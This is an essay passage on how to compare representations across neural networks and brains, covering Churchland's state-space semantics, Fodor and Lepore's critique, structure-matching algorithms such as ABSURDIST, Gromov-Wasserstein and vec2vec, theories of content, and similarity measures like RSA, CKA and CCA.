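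Churchland accepted that symmetry would leave two or more equally good translations, but he thought symmetrical arrangements "spectacularly unlikely" in networks with nonlinear units and millions of different connection strengths. He compared them to a drawing of a bearded face that looks the same upside down because the beard and hair swap places. We don't conclude from such a drawing that two pictures can never be the same.

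This argument is persuasive about exact symmetry, but it needs one correction. Churchland required only that the solid have no rotational symmetry, but because he also allowed mirror images to match, it must have no mirror symmetry either. For example, a kite in a two-dimensional activation space has no rotational symmetry, yet its reflection fits it perfectly with the left and right corners exchanged.

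Approximate symmetry is a bigger problem, because noise can then determine which pairing fits best. Some tasks encourage this kind of symmetry. If a network places all its prototypes equally far apart, as the smaller face networks may nearly have done, every possible pairing fits equally well. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho reported in 2020 that image classifiers approach this arrangement in their last hidden layer when training continues long after they classify all their training images correctly.

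### The inverted spectrum

Philosophers have long discussed a similar possibility about colour, called the inverted spectrum. John Locke imagined in 1690 that a violet might produce in one person's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. The two people would use colour words in the same way, so neither would ever discover the difference.

The shape of colour space determines whether the similarities between colours could also stay the same. Suppose the hues form a perfect circle, with red opposite green and yellow opposite blue. Reflecting the circle across the line from yellow to blue exchanges red and green without changing any distance. Two people who differed in this way would agree on how similar any two colours are, so a search for the best pairing would do equally well whether it paired red with red or with green.

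Human colour space isn't that regular. The strongest yellows are much lighter than the strongest blues, so exchanging yellow and blue while leaving light and dark alone would change which colours people judge similar. Exchanging red and green is harder to rule out, because the differences between the two sides are subtler. Comparing distances can't settle whether two people's experiences could differ even if all their similarities matched.

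The colour networks are uncomfortably close to the symmetrical case. The five prototypes in Townsend's hue networks nearly formed a regular pentagon (a correlation of 0.89), which matches itself in ten ways. If we wrongly paired the hues of two such networks by shifting each one place round the circle, their shared resemblance to the pentagon would alone give a correlation of roughly 0.79, compared with 0.92 for the right pairing. The right pairing would probably still have the higher correlation, but by a much smaller margin than one would expect from the 0.92 alone.

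### Finding all the pairs together

The number of possible pairings grows very quickly, from 24 for four points to more than a trillion for fifteen. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, avoided trying them one at a time. Their algorithm, ABSURDIST, has one unit for every possible pair, so two systems of fifteen concepts need 225 units. Each unit has an activation between 0 and 1, which starts near 0.5 and rises or falls according to its net input:

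net input = αE + βR − χI

E is any outside evidence that the two concepts correspond, R is the support from relations inside the two systems, and I is the competition from other pairs that involve either concept. The weights α, β and χ add up to 1, and α is 0 when the algorithm uses internal relations alone. To find R for concept q in one system and concept x in the other, ABSURDIST takes every other concept r in the first and y in the second and calculates

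e^(−|D(q,r) − D(x,y)|) × C(r,y)

where D is the distance between two concepts in the same system and C(r,y) is the present activation of the unit for r and y. It then adds up the results and divides by the number of other concepts. A pair therefore gains support when its distances to another pair match, and gains more if that other pair already looks right. After 4,000 rounds, every unit above 0.55 counts as a correspondence.

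ABSURDIST can separate concepts that seem indistinguishable at first. In one test, two of the five points had the same four distances to the others (187, 278, 333 and 400), but each distance led to a different point. ABSURDIST still paired both correctly every time, because it matched the points at the other end of those distances at the same time.

For their main tests, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random in a plane and made the second system by moving each point slightly. With noise of 0.3 percent, the algorithm paired every point correctly in fewer than half of the runs with three points, but in 74 percent of those with five and 92 percent of those with fifteen. Larger systems offer many more ways to pair points wrongly, but each extra point also adds a distance by which to identify all the others. This helps holism, because a concept's dependence on other concepts, which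 seemed to make sharing it impossible, can make its counterpart easier to find.

The noise was very small, however. Doubling it to 0.6 percent reduced the success rate by fifteen points, to 17 percent. That is still far better than chance, but two people's concepts surely differ by more than 0.6 percent. The second system was also a noisy copy of the first, so the tests don't measure how well the algorithm would match two systems that had developed separately.

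Goldstone and Rogosky then gave the algorithm a hint by starting the unit for one correct pair at 1. Without the hint, it had found an average of 31 percent of the pairs with fifteen points and 0.6 percent noise. With the hint, the average rose well above 35.6 percent, the most it could have reached if the hint had fixed only its own pair, because one secure pair provides evidence about all the others. In ordinary life, such a hint could come from a shared word or from two people pointing at the same dog.

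They also tried another kind of external evidence, the closeness of two points' raw coordinates. Matching by internal relations alone worked better than matching by coordinates alone, and weighting the two equally worked best. But comparing coordinates assumes that the two systems have the same axes, which Fodor and Lepore denied. The single hint doesn't require that assumption, so it is better evidence that internal and external information can work together.

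Goldstone and Rogosky concluded that people don't need identical concepts to communicate, as long as their concepts correspond. Correspondence is stricter than similarity. John's concept of an alligator may be similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two don't correspond, because his concept of a crocodile matches hers better. Fodor and Lepore would still want an argument that correctly pairing states also pairs their contents.

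### Brain activity in six people

Raizada and Connolly tested the idea on brains in *What Makes Different People's Representations Alike* (2012). They used scans, published by James Haxby and colleagues in 2001, of six people looking at faces, cats, houses, chairs, shoes, bottles, scissors and scrambled pictures. The scans measured activity in voxels, small cubes of brain tissue. For each person, Raizada and Connolly correlated the activity patterns for every pair of categories, which gave 28 similarities.

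They then hid one person's category labels and tried all 40,320 ways of putting them back. They kept the labelling whose similarities correlated best with the average of the other five people's. In the ventral temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, this gave the right label in 44 of 48 cases, or 91.7 percent, where guessing would give 12.5 percent. Every label was right for five of the six people. For the remaining person, the labels for bottles and scissors were swapped, as were those for shoes and chairs.

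The brain region was roughly the same in everyone, so Raizada and Connolly also chose the most informative voxels separately for each person, wherever they were. This gave between 473 and 1,346 voxels per person, with no voxel location common to all six brains. The method was still 87.5 percent accurate. This is a good answer to the claim that spaces with different numbers of dimensions can't be compared, at least if the aim is to find which states correspond.

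When Raizada and Connolly used one anatomical region at a time, accuracy ranged from zero in part of the frontal lobe to 77.1 percent in part of the fusiform cortex, which belongs to the visual system. This difference makes it less likely that the match came from something unrelated to seeing objects, such as a general change in attention.

However, the experiment used some labels, because averaging the other five people's similarities requires knowing which of their categories correspond. The averaging also removes much of the noise, so matching two individuals without labels would probably be harder. Raizada and Connolly also point out that the method can't work with only two categories, because there is just one similarity between them and it is the same in both directions. The method fails for three equally similar categories for the same reason it fails for the corners of a square.

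### Matching 93 colours

For 93 items there are about 10^144 pairings, so nobody could try them all. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport to match human judgements of colour with those of two language models. The method first allows partial matches. A table Γ records how much of each item in one system goes to each item in the other, and the method adjusts the table to make this total as small as possible:

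Σ (D(i,k) − D′(j,l))² × Γ(i,j) × Γ(k,l)

D and D′ are the distances in the two systems, and the sum is over all i and k in the first and all j and l in the second. Matching i with j and k with l adds little to the sum if i and k are about as far apart as j and l. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times with different settings and starting points and kept the solution with the smallest sum.

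The human data came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness, who rated how different pairs of colours looked. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same colours from their HEX codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. For comparison, the researchers also calculated distances in two standard colour spaces. RGB describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light, while LAB aims to reflect how different colours look. These are the results for each system when matched with the people who had typical colour vision:

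| System | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

Guessing would match one colour correctly on average. The correlations for GPT-4 and LAB are nearly the same, but the method matched 85 colours in one case and only four in the other. Spaces with a correlation of 0.7 can evidently still differ in ways that greatly affect the matching.

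But two structures can have a lot in common even when few colours are matched correctly. Many of the colours that GPT-3.5 got wrong were matched to a similar colour but still counted as errors. Rotating a nearly symmetrical colour circle by one step would also make every match wrong while preserving most of the similarities. The method also compares the sizes of distances, whereas a rank correlation uses only their order, so LAB could have lost matches simply because its distances grow at a different rate from people's ratings.

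The success with GPT-4 suggests that the human colour structure is asymmetrical enough for a search to recover most of it without labels. This bears on the inverted spectrum, since a close symmetry should have produced a rival solution with many colours exchanged. But the human ratings were averages over hundreds of people, which hides individual differences and reduces noise. GPT-4 also learned from human writing, which presumably includes many descriptions of colours and their codes, so its agreement with people is not independent. The models' ratings were answers to questions, not activation vectors, so they don't show how either model arranges colours in its hidden layers.

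### Translating between text embeddings

A text embedding is a vector that a model produces for a sentence or passage. Texts with similar meanings usually have nearby vectors, and search engines use embeddings to find relevant documents. Two models may give the same text quite different vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that learns to translate between two models' embeddings without any examples of vectors from both models for the same text.

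They gave vec2vec a million vectors from each of two models. The vectors represented different passages, so there was no correct pairing to find in the training data. The translator carries vectors from both models into a shared space and out again, and its training combines four requirements:

- **Plausibility.** Other networks try to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool them.
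- **Reconstruction.** A vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own model should come back almost unchanged.
- **Round trips.** A vector translated into the other model's space and back should also return almost unchanged.
- **Relations.** Vectors should keep roughly the same similarities to one another after translation.

The first three requirements would not be enough. A translator could in principle send every passage about football to the place for cookery and back again without violating any of them, if the two topics had equally many vectors in similar arrangements. The last requirement raises the penalty for such exchanges, but an exchange between perfectly symmetrical arrangements would still satisfy all four.

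To test it, Jha and colleagues translated the vectors of new passages and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 vectors in the other model's space belonged to the same passage. They tried twenty directions among five models. Six needed no translation, because comparing the raw vectors was already at least 99 percent accurate. All six were between three models built on an earlier network, BERT, which probably gave them similar axes from the start. In the other fourteen, comparing the raw vectors was no better than chance, while vec2vec found the right passage between 82 and nearly 100 percent of the time.

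Gromov–Wasserstein matching found almost none of the right passages in those fourteen directions, even though it received both models' vectors for the same passages. So a failed search doesn't prove that the structure lacks the necessary information. Training vec2vec was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues had to start it several times and keep the best result. A simpler follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations, which can rotate and stretch a space but not bend it.

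Accuracy also depended on the texts. When translating between the models Granite and GTE, vec2vec found the right passage for 95 percent of texts like those it had trained on and 95 percent of tweets, but only 8 percent of hospital records. The average cosine similarity between a translated vector and the correct one was nearly the same for all three (0.87, 0.85 and 0.85). Accuracy probably fell on hospital records because they resemble one another, so a translated vector can be close to the correct record's vector but even closer to those of other records. On average, about 345 other records were closer than the correct one, which is much better than chance but not accurate enough to identify a patient.

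Even a rough translation of an embedding can reveal something about the text. Jha and colleagues warn that someone who stole a database of embeddings, but had no access to the model that produced them, could use vec2vec to work out what the original documents were about. They also take their results to support a strong version of the hypothesis that different models converge on the same representations.

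The models all learned from human writing, probably with much overlap, and both sets of training vectors came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. That collection covers many topics, so the translator has a rich and irregular structure to work with. Under these conditions, the relations between vectors can be enough to find which ones correspond. Two people with different experiences may have less in common, but they can also use shared words and point at objects, and even a single hint greatly improved ABSURDIST's matching.

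## Similar structure and the same content

Two points may differ in meaning even if a search pairs them and all the distances in the two networks match. Suppose one network recognises four people from photographs and another recognises four different people from recordings of their voices. By luck, the four prototypes in each network form the same tetrahedron, so the right pairing gives a correlation of 1. Hardly anyone would say that the point for Ana's face has the same content as the point it is paired with, which stands for Omar's voice.

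The two networks could be even more alike. We could remove the connections between the face network's input and hidden layers, attach a microphone, and train new connections so that each of the four voices produces one of the four old prototypes. We could leave the later connections unchanged. Even identical activation vectors in the same hidden units can therefore be about different things.

This is a counterexample to Laakso and Cottrell's claim that matching distances are enough for representations to have the same content. It doesn't count against their measure as they use it, because they compare only responses to the same samples.

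### Fodor and Lepore's rejoinder

In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore accused Churchland of confusing two kinds of space. In a semantic space, each dimension stands for a property, such as how heavy a thing is, while in a neural space it is only a neuron's level of activity. They had asked how people with different semantic dimensions could have similar concepts, and Churchland answered with a measure for neural spaces. Their complaint can be set out like this:

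1. The Laakso–Cottrell measure shows at most that two systems are in similar neural states.
2. Similar neural states need not have similar contents.
3. So the measure doesn't show that the contents are similar, unless someone supplies a principle that connects the two.

Fodor and Lepore considered whether physicalism could supply this principle. On one version, each individual thought is an individual brain state. On a stronger version, brain states of exactly the same kind always have the same content. Neither version implies anything about states of two different brains that are only counterparts under some mapping. They compared Churchland's question to asking how a vacuum tube and a transistor can both be amplifiers, which is interesting but has nothing in particular to do with meaning.

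Churchland did propose a connecting principle, in a 1998 passage that Shea quotes. According to this principle, a point's content depends on both its position relative to the other contentful points in the space and its causal relations to stable features of the environment. The charge of simple confusion therefore seems unfair, but Fodor and Lepore are right that the measurements don't establish the principle. Relative position is also the same in the face and voice networks, so under the principle only causal relations can distinguish their contents.

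Fodor and Lepore's second argument concerns a small space that fits inside a larger one. Suppose one person's concept ROCK is a position on three dimensions: hard–soft, black–white and heavy–light. Another person puts ROCK at the same position on those three, but she also has an animacy dimension and thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. The two concepts match on every dimension the first person has, yet they don't seem similar. Fodor and Lepore conclude that embedding one space in another need not preserve content.

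This argument is weaker against Laakso and Cottrell than against a theory that ignores the extra dimension. Suppose ROCK and DOG are 0.5 apart on the three shared dimensions, and the second person's extra dimension is animacy. If she puts dogs at 0.9 and rocks at 0, as most people would, the distance grows to about 1.03. If she puts rocks at 0.9 too, the distance stays at 0.5 and ROCK moves away from lifeless things instead, so her odd belief affects the distances. Fodor and Lepore also took Churchland to mean that one person's dimensions must be a subset of the other's, but the passage they quote allows the shared shape to lie at any angle to the axes. Shea traces the argument to the microfeature reading and replies that networks with different numbers of units can sort samples into the same clusters. None of this solves the problem of collateral information.

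Fodor and Lepore's last argument is that a match in geometry doesn't even guarantee the same kind of brain state. Suppose a pattern of activity across certain neurons makes an animal flee. If the same neurons, connected to one another as before, were part of a larger brain, the pattern might do something else or nothing at all, because its effects depend on what else the neurons connect to. The argument seems right if we classify brain states by their function. It counts against any theory on which geometry alone fixes content, but it suggests that such a theory could be improved by considering what the states do.

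### Tiffany's objection

Tiffany, in *Semantics San Diego Style* (1999), was more sympathetic to Churchland, but thought he had explained only how to identify vehicles. As Shea reports it, his objection to the labels goes roughly like this:

1. The comparison needs labels to pair the points of the two spaces.
2. Labels can do this only if they already give the points' contents.
3. So the comparison depends on a separate theory of content.

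Shea rejects the second premise. A label such as "sample 17" identifies the photograph that produced a point, and we can use it without knowing what the photograph shows. Churchland rejects the first premise by searching for the best fit.

These replies have different consequences for the face and voice networks. No sample goes to both networks, so sample labels don't pair any of the points and the measure doesn't apply. Churchland's search pairs all of them and finds a perfect match. Doing without labels helps answer Tiffany, but makes it harder to explain why the two networks have different contents.

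Tiffany also argued that Churchland's way of giving content to clusters assumes conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept's content depends on its relations to other concepts. Churchland could accept this, since he was willing to be a holist. Shea thinks Churchland may be committed to this view. Shea avoids it in his own theory by using the arrangement of points only to find the clusters.

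### How easily structures match

A structural correspondence is a mapping between two sets that preserves a pattern of relations among their members. If we can choose the relations freely, such a mapping exists between any two sets of equal size. For example, we could pair the four face prototypes with four coins and define the "separation" of two coins as the distance between the prototypes paired with them. The coins would then have the same structure as the prototypes. The mathematician Max Newman made this kind of objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world.

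The natural remedy is to exclude relations invented for the purpose and count only independent ones, such as how similar people's faces really are. Matches are no longer guaranteed, but small structures still match quite often. Four points have six distances between them. If the distances only have to rank in the same order, and we can pair the points however we like, about one in 30 random lists of six distances will match a given list. With five points, the figure is about one in 30,000. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for a close match between large structures.

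But large structures can match without having the same content. Age and sex affect both faces and voices, and relatives often look and sound alike, so a face network and a voice network trained on the same hundred people might arrange them in similar ways. Such a match wouldn't be a coincidence, but we couldn't use it to tell whether a network represents faces or voices.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that philosophers who base content on structure rarely think a structural correspondence is enough by itself. They disagree about what else is needed.

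### Clusters and polytopes

One candidate is correlation. The face network's hidden activations vary with faces and the voice network's vary with voices, so correlation would distinguish them. But it can't be the whole answer, because a theory of content must also allow for mistakes. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation", gives the example of someone wearing glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. Their visual system has as much information as before about where things are, but at first they reach to the wrong side. It is natural to say that the visual system misrepresents where things are, but the amount of information can't explain the error.

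Correlation also doesn't determine which of several things a state represents. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, so their activity correlates with an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and part of a texture. Baker and colleagues distinguish states that merely carry information from states whose information the system could use, and from states whose information it does use. They don't rank these notions as more or less correct, and computer scientists can do a lot with the first alone, but it leaves open what a state represents.

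Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, proposed a way to identify the vehicles in a network and argued that they really do represent. His earlier thesis sets out the theory in detail. It starts from the fact that trained networks often respond correctly to new samples. If new photographs of Ana produce points in the same cluster as the training photographs of her, this helps to explain the success, provided that the photographs have something relevant in common. On Shea's rule, a cluster represents a property that meets three conditions:

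- The samples that produce points in the cluster have it in common.
- It distinguishes them from the samples in the layer's other clusters.
- It is causally or constitutively relevant to whether samples have the properties that the output units represent.

The output units get their content from the designer's purpose in training the network. In an animal, natural selection might supply the purpose instead. The hidden layer therefore gets its content from the outputs, as Shea acknowledges.

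He retells an unpublished case that shows why success with new samples matters. A network learned to distinguish photographs with tanks from photographs without them, then failed completely on a new batch. The photographers had taken the tank pictures in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network was responding to the difference in light. On Shea's account, any clusters in its hidden layer would not represent tanks, because they don't explain any success with new pictures of tanks.

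A cluster's position isn't part of its content, so two networks can represent the same people while arranging the clusters quite differently, as Townsend's smaller face networks did. Shea treats a high score on the Laakso–Cottrell measure as sufficient but not necessary for the same contents when networks have the same task and samples. Shea's view makes shared concepts much easier to explain than Churchland's theory does, but content no longer explains why one network treats apples as more like pears and another treats them as more like hammers. Shea regards that as another way networks can differ.

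The philosopher Feraz Azhar proposed different vehicles in *Polytopes as Vehicles of Informational Content in Feedforward Neural Networks* (2016). He divides the hidden layer's activation space into regions according to the output each point leads to. If a single layer of connections leads to the output, the boundaries between regions are flat, so each region is a polytope, a polygon or polyhedron generalised to any number of dimensions. Azhar defines a region's content using mutual information, which here measures how much learning which region a point is in reduces uncertainty about the stimulus.

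Polytopes fill the whole space, so every photograph's point lies in one, even if it is far from any cluster. But polytopes are less useful when a hidden layer makes distinctions that the outputs don't, as NETtalk's did between vowels and consonants.

### Resemblance and maps

While Shea and Azhar begin with the samples that produce a point, other philosophers have tried to preserve a larger role for structure. O'Brien argued in 1998 that connectionism is committed to a resemblance theory of mental content if its processes depend on its vehicles as closely as some philosophers believed. He and Jonathan Opie developed such a theory in *Notes toward a Structuralist Theory of Mental Representation* (2004), which holds that a set of activation patterns represents a domain because the physical relations among the patterns mirror relations among the things in the domain. In effect, they turned Shepard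 and Chipman's second-order isomorphism into an account of how representations get their content.

Resemblance alone would let the face network represent voices as well as faces. O'Brien and Opie therefore also require interpretation, meaning the vehicle must affect how the system is disposed to behave towards the thing represented. This requirement could distinguish the two networks if one guides responses to faces and the other guides responses to voices. The difference in content would then come from behaviour, and resemblance would explain why that behaviour tends to succeed.

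Churchland moved in a similar direction in *Neurophilosophy at Work* and *Plato's Camera* (2012). He compared a trained activation space to a map. The map represents a whole domain, such as human faces, because the distances between its prototypes match the objective similarities in that domain. A momentary activation vector is like the "you are here" mark and shows where the present stimulus belongs on the map. Churchland thought the map gets its content from its structure and not from the mark, much as a road map represents a region even when nobody is using it to find their location.

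The comparison with maps explains how a system can know about a domain beyond the stimulus in front of it. It is less helpful with the face and voice networks, whose maps have the same shape. A road map of one village might happen to fit another, but we wouldn't call it a map of both, because we know which village the mapmaker surveyed. A brain has no mapmaker, so Churchland would need to appeal to how the brain acquired the map or what it uses the map for. He could also reply that real domains are rich enough to make such coincidences unlikely. That is reasonable for accidental matches, but the similarity between domains like faces and voices may not be accidental.

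### A mistaken identification

Suppose the face network receives a photograph of Ana's sister and gives Ana's name. The accounts differ over this mistake as well as over the two networks:

| Account | Face and voice networks | Photograph of Ana's sister |
|---|---|---|
| Shea | Different contents, because the samples in their clusters share different properties | An error in the hidden layer if the point falls in Ana's cluster |
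| Azhar | Different contents, because their regions carry information about different stimuli | An error in the hidden layer, because the point lies in the region for "Ana" |
| O'Brien and Opie | Different contents only if the networks guide behaviour towards different things | The network applies the state that corresponds to Ana to the wrong person |
| Churchland's maps | The same content, if structure alone decides | A correct map with the mark in the wrong place |

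Shea and Azhar can disagree about where the mistake happens. Suppose the hidden layer has one cluster for women and another for men, and the sister's point falls among the women. On Shea's account, the hidden layer has classified her correctly and the error comes later. He also allows the reverse, where the hidden layer misclassifies a sample and the network gives the right answer by luck. Neither case is possible on Azhar's account if a region's content matches the output it leads to.

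If the sister's point falls outside every cluster, it is less clear what Shea should say. In one version of his theory, every point gets its content from a combination of cluster centres, so hers has some content too. In the bolder version, only the clusters matter, so the hidden layer may not have represented anything about her.

Azhar faces a different problem, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. If photographs of Ana's sister regularly land in the region for Ana, the region carries information about both women, and we need a reason to say that it represents Ana and not "Ana or her sister". Shea avoids this problem by relying on what the designer trained the network to do. Azhar looks for a solution in the details of how a region carries information about its causes.

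Churchland's map comparison also distinguishes two kinds of error. Confusing Ana with her sister once is like misreading one's position on an accurate map. But if the network placed all sisters at the same point, the map itself would be inaccurate, and better photographs wouldn't help the network tell them apart.

### Structures that a system uses

Williams develops the idea of use into two tests. The first is whether later processing is sensitive to the relation. He borrows an example from Shea in which neurons differ slightly in colour, and the differences happen to mirror something in the world. These differences represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. The second test is whether success at a task depends on the correspondence. A frog's brain might use the distances between its patterns, and those distances might match the distances between asteroids in a distant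 galaxy, but the match would be irrelevant to whether the frog catches flies.

Place cells in a rat's hippocampus are a better candidate. Each is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short path to a goal, so the rat will navigate well only if the connections match the layout of its surroundings.

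The face network may fail the first test. Its output units only divide the activation space with flat boundaries, so moving all of Ben's points further from Ana's, while keeping them in Ben's region, wouldn't change its answers. The distances between the people might match real similarities and still have no effect on what the network does. This is a serious problem for inferring shared content from the Laakso–Cottrell measure, which compares all the distances whether or not the networks use them.

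Williams applies the tests to language models trained only on text. In some of these models, the similarities between the activation patterns for colour words partly match the similarities between the colours. But the patterns could match the colours only because they match how people use colour words, which in turn matches the colours. A model that relied on the correspondence with word use would represent facts about language, even though its patterns also corresponded to the colours.

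There is some evidence that language models use relations between activation vectors. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick studied how models answer questions about capital cities. At certain layers, the model adds a vector that changes its likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it tended to move the model towards the right capitals, such as Beijing for China, but had no effect in 37 percent of cases. Williams speculates that the model may calculate the step from "France" to "Paris" and repeat it from "Poland". If so, later processing is sensitive to a relation between points, as the first test requires.

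The second test depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone had heard and people went on writing "Warsaw". A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland, but the first stage of training would count its answer as a success, because that stage rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text. Many models have a second stage, in which people compare answers and their preferences guide further training. Williams argues that this stage gives more reason to count facts about the world as part of the task, because people can prefer an answer for being true.

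He therefore thinks that text-only models may have real-world content, but that more evidence is needed to tell. Two language models could match each other perfectly, and also match human judgements of colour, even if both represented only how people use colour words.

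## Invariance and the later measures of similarity

Whether two systems match perfectly also depends on which differences the measure ignores. Suppose we take network X from the earlier worked example, multiply the activations of its second hidden unit by five, and divide that unit's outgoing weights by five. (A logistic unit can't go above 1, but many newer networks use units with no upper limit.) The next layer receives exactly the same totals as before, so the network gives the same answers. But the points have moved:

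| Stimulus | Network X | Stretched copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.5) |
| B | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.1, 1.5) |
| C | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.5) |
| D | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 4.5) |

C is 0.80 from both A and D in the original, but in the copy it is 0.80 from A and 4.00 from D. The Laakso–Cottrell correlation between the original and the copy is only about 0.62.

Some later measures give the stretched copy a perfect score because a later layer can compute the same weighted sums from it as from the original. Others give it a lower score because the distances have changed. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) orders several measures by the mappings they allow between two layers. The strictest allows only reordering of the units, so a rotated copy would count as different. Others allow rotations, and the loosest allow any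 linear mapping, including the stretch.

### Dissimilarity tables for brains and models

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, starts with a table for each system that has one row and one column per stimulus. Each entry is the dissimilarity between the system's responses to two stimuli. The diagonal contains only zeros and the half below it repeats the half above, so researchers compare two systems by correlating the entries above the diagonal in their tables. If they use Euclidean distance and Pearson correlation, this is the Laakso–Cottrell measure. Kriegeskorte's *Introduction to representational similarity analysis* (2015), a set of workshop slides, lists Laakso and Cottrell in its references.

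Neuroscientists often choose other options at both steps. One common dissimilarity is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two response patterns. If a picture raises the activity of every voxel by the same amount, its Euclidean distances to other pictures change but its correlation distances don't. This is useful when the overall level of activity varies for reasons unrelated to the picture. But correlation distance depends on the axes in a way that Euclidean distance doesn't. Reversing a hidden unit can change the correlation distance, even though it makes no difference to what the network does. Correlation distance is also undefined for stimulus A in network X, because both units respond equally, leaving no variation to correlate.

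*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared many such distances on brain data. The distance that did best differed between experiments but was the same across brain regions within an experiment.

The second choice is how to compare the tables. Many researchers use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the dissimilarities. This is a sensible precaution with brain scans, since there is little reason to expect their distances to be proportional to those in a model. But it discards information, so a triangle with sides 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 perfectly matches one with sides 0.3, 0.4 and 0.69, although the second is nearly flat. Using ranks also doesn't make the stretched copy match X, since their rank correlation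 is still only 0.67.

In one well-known use of these tables, researchers showed the same 92 pictures to people in a scanner and to monkeys with electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. In both species, responses to animate and inanimate things differed from each other more than, for example, responses to faces and bodies did. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Object representations match closely between man and monkey* also gives each picture a score, by correlating its 91 distances from the other pictures in one species with the same distances in the other.

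Researchers can also test a computational model by comparing the table it predicts with the table from a brain region, as Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*.

### Rotating one representation onto another

Churchland imagined turning one solid until its corners met those of another. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis does this with labelled points. (Procrustes was a robber in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit his bed.) We first shift each set of points so that its average is at zero, then scale it so that its squared activations add up to 1. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the resulting vectors for stimulus i in the two networks, the distance is

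d = the smallest possible value of √(Σ |xᵢ − Ryᵢ|²)

where R can be any rotation or reflection. A perfect fit gives 0, and no pair can score above √2, or about 1.41. The two layers need the same number of dimensions. We can add units that always stay at zero to the smaller layer, or reduce both layers to the same number of main directions, as *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) does. The distance between networks X and Y is 0, because Y is X at half the size, while the distance between X and its stretched copy is about 0.56.

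Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, needs no fitting. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it to the comparison of neural networks and named Laakso and Cottrell's work among the studies they built on. The linear version also begins by subtracting each unit's average activation. To find the similarity K(i,j) of stimuli i and j in one network, we multiply their centred activations unit by unit and add up the products. L(i,j) is the same quantity in the other network. Then

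CKA = Σ K(i,j)L(i,j) / √(Σ K(i,j)² × Σ L(i,j)²)

where each sum covers all pairs of stimuli, including each stimulus with itself. In matrix notation, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, this equals ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling leave it the same, so X and Y score 1. X and its stretched copy score about 0.71.

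A kernel is any suitable rule for calculating the similarity of two stimuli. Kornblith and colleagues also tried the radial basis function, or RBF, kernel e^(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the stimuli and σ determines how quickly similarity falls as d increases. When σ is small, only close neighbours matter. The linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and most later researchers used the linear one.

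CKA is closely related to RSA. If we fill an RSA table with squared Euclidean distances, subtract the average of each row and each column, and add back the average of the whole table, we get the table K multiplied by −2. The cosine similarity between two such tables is exactly linear CKA.

### Any linear map

Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, gives the stretched copy a perfect score. It looks for a weighted sum of the units in one layer and a weighted sum of the units in the other that rise and fall together across the stimuli as closely as possible:

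ρ₁ = the largest possible correlation between a·x and b·y

where x and y are the two layers' activation vectors for a stimulus, and a and b are lists of weights. It then looks for a second pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on until the smaller layer has no directions left. The usual summary is the average of these correlations:

similarity = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

where p is the number of units in the smaller layer. For X and its copy, CCA can give the stretched unit a fifth of the weight, so both correlations are 1.

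CCA is unaffected by any invertible linear map, meaning any reversible combination of rotating, stretching and slanting the space. This makes it suitable for studying what information a later layer can read by adding up weighted activations. But the score averages over only as many directions as the smaller layer has. A one-unit layer that copied X's second unit would therefore score 1 with X, even though that unit responds identically to A and C.

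CCA also gives a direction in which the points hardly vary the same weight as one in which they vary a lot. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) therefore first uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which each layer's points vary most, and keeps just enough of them to account for 99 percent of the variance. It then applies CCA to those directions. The result stays the same under an invertible linear map only if the map doesn't change which directions the first step keeps.

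Raghu and colleagues found that the first 25 SVCCA directions of a 512-unit layer in an image classifier gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512. These directions weren't individual units. When they further restricted the layer to the 100 units most important to those directions, accuracy fell below what the first 20 directions achieved alone. This is more evidence against reading content off the separate axes.

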